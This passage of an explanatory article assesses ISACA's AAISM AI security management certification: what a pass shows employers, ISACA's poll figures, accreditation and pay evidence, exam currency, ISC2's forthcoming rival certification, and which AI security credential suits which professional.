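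Someone must also have the authority to switch the assistant off. Destination Certification's guide gives that decision to the system's owner, with advice from the security manager, and says the exam consistently tests this. The rule makes sense for a system that approves loans, because switching it off could stop the business. For an email assistant, the company would do better to let the security team act first and consult the owner afterwards, because employees can go back to searching their own mail. As part of its continuity plan (task 17), the company should confirm that they can still do so after a year of relying on the assistant.

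## What the AAISM shows an employer, and when another credential suits better

An employer who sees the AAISM on a CV can infer that the person held an active CISM or CISSP when ISACA certified them, and that they passed a multiple-choice exam on managing AI security. The credential doesn't show that the person has secured an AI system. There seems to be no published evidence yet that holders do better work, earn more or find jobs more easily. The AAISM is little more than a year old, which partly explains the lack of evidence, but ISACA could already publish the number of holders and the pass rate.

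### What a pass establishes

Much of the assurance comes from the prerequisite. A holder who qualified through the CISM has at least three years of security experience. The exam adds evidence that they know the main threats to AI systems and can choose a sensible response from four options. In the email assistant example, a holder should know that the company needs an inventory and should classify its data, but the certification doesn't show whether they would have found the forgotten salary spreadsheet.

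The AAISM includes no labs (practical exercises on a computer), according to ISACA's April 2026 comparison chart. ISACA left them out deliberately, since its certification for cybersecurity analysts, the CCOA, has 13. In the chart, ISACA suggests hands-on AI courses as a complement to the AAISM. A manager who commissions security tests may not need to know how to run them, but an employer hiring someone to test its chatbots by attacking them should look for other proof of that skill.

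ISACA does not appear to check AI experience, so interviewers have to. Candidates who have done the work will be able to talk about the problems they ran into, so an interviewer can find out fairly quickly by asking them to describe one AI system they assessed, what they required of the supplier, what the tests found and what they changed as a result.

Employers should also check that both the AAISM and the CISM or CISSP it requires are still active. They can verify an ISACA certification through the digital badges ISACA issues on Credly. The figure in ISACA's *CISM has been earned by more than 100,000 information security professionals* covers everyone who has earned the CISM since 2002, whereas ISACA's certification page lists just over 48,000 current holders. The two figures may come from different dates, but they suggest that about half of those who earned the CISM no longer hold it.

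### What ISACA's surveys measure

ISACA supports its case for AI credentials with a yearly AI Pulse Poll of "digital trust professionals", its term for people in fields such as IT audit, governance, security and privacy. It covers the 2024 poll in *The AI Reality*, the 2025 poll in *Digital trust pros say increased AI skills and knowledge needed* (2025), and the latest, from May 2026, in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

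| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 3,270 | 3,029 | More than 3,400 |
| Believe staff at their organisation use AI | 70% | 81% | 90% |
| Organisation has an AI policy | 15% | 28% | 38% |

In 2024, 40% of respondents said their organisation offered no AI training. In 2025, 32% said that no employees received any, as Maundrill reported. Only 22% of organisations trained all their staff that year, according to KBI.Media's *New ISACA Research* (2025), and 89% of respondents expected to need AI training within two years to advance their careers.

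KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* (2026) reported that 56% of respondents to the 2026 poll were unsure how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. In ISACA's survey of 681 European professionals, which Lagonsin covered in April, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt one, and only 21% said it could do so within half an hour.

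Maundrill reported that in a separate ISACA survey, *State of Cybersecurity 2026*, 54% of organisations were involved in onboarding or implementing AI, up from 46% in 2024, but gave no sample size. Trainocate advertises an AAISM course with another finding from the survey, that only 8% of organisations regularly rehearse their response to an AI incident.

These figures are reasonable evidence that many organisations need training and better incident plans. They are respondents' impressions of their own employers, and an auditor may not know what training the sales department gets, but the gaps are large enough that some error would not change the conclusion. The figures do not show that the AAISM closes those gaps, because none of the reported results compares AAISM holders with similar managers who lack the credential, and the 2025 poll came out before the AAISM existed.

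ISACA also sells credentials meant to address the gaps its polls report. The launch announcement, *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*, opens with the finding that 95% of professionals worry about criminals exploiting generative AI. When ISACA previewed the 2026 poll, it followed the results with a list of its new AI credentials. ISACA chose the questions and had a commercial reason to publicise the gaps, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

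Respondents in *State of Cybersecurity 2026* considered threat detection and response, and identity and access management (controlling who can use which systems), the most important skills, according to Maundrill. The AAISM touches on both, but an employer short of people who can do this work needs practitioners more than another certified manager.

### Learning on the job

ISACA's best argument for the exam, made in a blog post, is that on-the-job learning is fragmented and reactive. The post gives the example of a security professional at a financial institution who knows a fraud-detection model well but has never dealt with a model that writes text or helps to diagnose patients. The same person might learn to handle a prompt injection attack and still know little about biased algorithms or long-term privacy risks.

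That is plausible, because people learn from the problems their employer happens to have and must study the others for the exam. The post is less convincing when it cites a poll finding that only 41% of organisations believe they adequately address ethical concerns in AI, because that figure doesn't show how their security staff learned the job.

The argument also supports studying the subject more than it supports certification. A manager could work through the exam outline and read the manual without taking the exam. Passing the exam adds proof of that knowledge for people who have not worked with the manager, such as a new employer or a consultancy's clients. That proof is less useful to a manager who plans to stay in their current job and whose boss already trusts their work.

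### Holders, accreditation, recognition and pay

ISACA's certification page lists the number of holders for five of its older certifications, from about 8,000 for the CGEIT to 151,000 for the CISA, but not for the AAISM. In October 2026 ISACA's Chris Dimitriadis told journalists that uptake of its AI training had been positive, especially in Europe, the US and Asia, but Maundrill's report of his remarks contains no numbers.

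ISACA does not appear to have published a pass rate either. A training company's pass rate is not useful unless the company says how many of its students took the exam and how it learned their results. Even an accurate figure would describe only that company's students.

It is harder to establish whether the AAISM is accredited. Accreditors check certification programmes against ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. Help Net Security's *ANSI Accreditation Awarded to CISA and CISM Certifications* (2005) reported that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredited the CISA and the CISM under this standard in September 2005. Their accreditation does not automatically extend to a newer programme such as the AAISM.

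Employers should treat the AAISM's ANSI accreditation as unproven unless ISACA or ANSI confirms it. O*NET OnLine lists the certification as ANSI-accredited, but the entry still includes an invitation to join the beta programme, so its text predates the finished certification. The entry also says that the AAISM requires no more than two years of work experience, which overlooks the experience required for the CISM. *Certification Finder Help*, on the US government careers site CareerOneStop, explains that a mark like this can refer to the organisation rather than the certification. Anyone whose contracts require accredited certifications should ask ISACA for written proof.

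Government recognition is clearer, at least in the United States. The Defense Department approved the CISM in 2024 under Manual 8140.03, its rules on qualifications for cyber staff. The AAISM is not on version 2.1 of the department's list of approved qualifications, according to Training Camp's *The Advanced in AI Security Management Certification Explained* (2026). Training Camp sells an AAISM course, so it would have good reason to mention an approval. AAISM holders who need a qualification for a Defense Department cyber post can use their CISM.

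ISACA's vice chair, Jamie Norton, called the AAISM "the signal hiring managers are looking for" in GovTech Review's *ISACA launches AI-centric certification for security professionals*. He said this at the launch, before hiring managers could have had much experience of the certification. A count of job advertisements that name the AAISM would test his claim, but none seems to be available. Job seekers can make a rough count by searching their usual job sites for "AAISM", then for "CISM" with "AI".

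Sellers are least reliable about pay. Training Camp advertises "a rising salary premium" for AI governance and security roles and gives no source. Tech Jack Solutions acknowledges that no salary data exists yet for the AAISM and instead uses figures for CISM holders, whose median pay was US$155,000 in a 2025 survey by the training company Skillsoft. ISACA puts the CISM average at more than US$149,000.

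Neither CISM figure can show what the AAISM adds, because AAISM holders already have the CISM or the CISSP. A useful study would compare CISM holders who have the AAISM with those in similar jobs who don't. Even then, a difference in pay might have little to do with the certificate, because early candidates may be unusually ambitious or work for companies that already pay well for AI skills.

| Evidence | CISM | AAISM |
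|---|---|---|
| Current holders | More than 48,000 | No published figure found |
| ISO/IEC 17024 accreditation | Awarded in 2005 | Listed by O*NET OnLine, but unconfirmed |
| US Defense Department approval | Since 2024 | Not on version 2.1 of the list |
| Pay | Average above US$149,000, according to ISACA | No reliable figure found |

An employer that wants an established, widely recognised signal therefore gets most of it from the CISM. It can reasonably count the AAISM slightly in a candidate's favour, but requiring it would reduce the number of applicants for an uncertain benefit.

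### Is the exam up to date?

The ISACA exam content outline does not mention AI agents, but a manager at a company that uses them will have to deal with them when assessing the threat landscape (task 5), designing a security architecture for AI (task 10) or overseeing the outputs of AI systems (task 20). Candidates cannot tell from the outline how many questions, if any, concern agents. ISC2's guidance on AI in the CISSP exam is more explicit and includes least privilege for agents.

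ISACA responds to the worry that its exams will become outdated by saying that they focus on "core knowledge that will remain relevant for the foreseeable future", while its experts follow changes in security. This is a sensible way to write an outline, because "Identify and assess the AI threat landscape" will still make sense in five years, whereas a list of today's attacks would not. But an outline this general can stay the same while the exam questions become outdated, and outsiders would not notice.

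Shepherd reported that ISACA says it is updating its certifications faster, but ISACA does not seem to have announced a date for a new AAISM outline. For now, an employer that relies on AI agents should ask candidates about them directly, especially about what an agent may do without a person's approval and who can stop it.

### ISC2's certification and the "first and only" claim

The AAISM will soon have a competitor from ISC2, the body that issues the CISSP. ISC2's current certifications include AI content, but its chief operating officer, Casey Marks, said in *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* (Dubie, 2026) that practitioners now face responsibilities and risks that those certifications don't cover. He pointed to gaps in knowledge about prompt injection, data poisoning and *model inversion*, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training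 data.

The new certification does not have a name yet. Poireault reported that ISC2 had drawn on surveys of 10,000 professionals about the work involved, and wanted 3,000 volunteers for a pilot exam in December 2026. If the pilot succeeds, the certification should be available in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps as early as January. The pilot covers six domains:

- the basics of AI and how to secure it
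- governance, including ethics, risk and legal compliance
- protection of data, privacy and the models themselves
- the design and building of secure AI systems, including control over who can use them
- the secure running of AI systems and the response to incidents
- threats and testing throughout a system's life

Governance is one of these six domains, but it makes up almost a third of the AAISM exam. ISC2 intends its exam for people who design, deploy and maintain AI systems securely, so it will probably be more technical, though the pilot could still change it.

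ISC2's credential also has different entry requirements. Candidates need no earlier certification if they have four years of paid, full-time experience in cybersecurity or AI-related fields, including two years in cybersecurity and one in at least two of the exam's domains. An active CISSP, or one of five other ISC2 certifications, can replace the whole requirement, but CISM holders will have to show relevant experience. ISC2's credential may therefore give employers some evidence of AI experience if the holder qualified through work, but if the holder qualified through the CISSP, it gives no more than the AAISM does.

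ISC2's plans also weaken ISACA's 2025 description of the AAISM as the "first and only" AI-centric security management certification. Other AI security certifications already exist. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) reports that CompTIA, which certifies IT workers at many levels, launched SecAI+ on 17 February 2026. It also lists three certifications from GIAC, which is known for technical security exams (the GAIPS, GOAA and GASAE), and the AI Governance Professional (AIGP) from the privacy association IAPP.

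None of these is obviously a security *management* certification, so ISACA's claim may hold if read narrowly, though "first" is easier to defend than "only". Neither word is a strong reason to choose the AAISM, because a manager choosing in December 2026 has several reasonable options, and being first does not make an exam good.

### Which credential for whom

For a CISM holder who runs a security programme, the AAISM is the natural choice if the organisation is buying or building AI systems and the manager is responsible for securing them. The tasks it covers match the job, and much of the continuing education can count towards both certifications. It makes most sense when the employer pays, or when the manager expects to change jobs and wants a credential to show employers who don't know their work. Someone who already does this work and has no plans to move could take a good course instead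 and lose little.

A CISSP holder in a technical post should probably wait a few months for ISC2's certification. It looks closer to the work of designing and testing systems, and the CISSP will satisfy its experience requirement. If they need a credential sooner for a job application, the GIAC exams and SecAI+ are the first to compare. The AAISM is the better option for someone about to move into management, where they would write policies and supplier requirements.

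The AAIR suits most risk managers better, provided they hold one of its many accepted qualifications. It concentrates on how an AI failure could harm the organisation and how to explain that to a board, whereas more than a third of the AAISM exam is about technologies and controls. A risk manager whose only qualification is the CRISC can take the AAIR but not the AAISM. One who also runs the security programme and holds the CISM could justify taking the AAISM instead, but would need a specific reason to take both.

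Someone with neither the CISM nor the CISSP cannot take the AAISM yet, and should not earn either one just to qualify. The CISM is worth having for a career in security management, with or without an AI credential. Engineers who already defend AI systems can consider SecAI+ or GIAC now, or ISC2's certification in 2027 if they have the four years it requires. People who come to AI from law, privacy or policy will find the AIGP closer to their work, and Training Camp notes that it has no security prerequisite.
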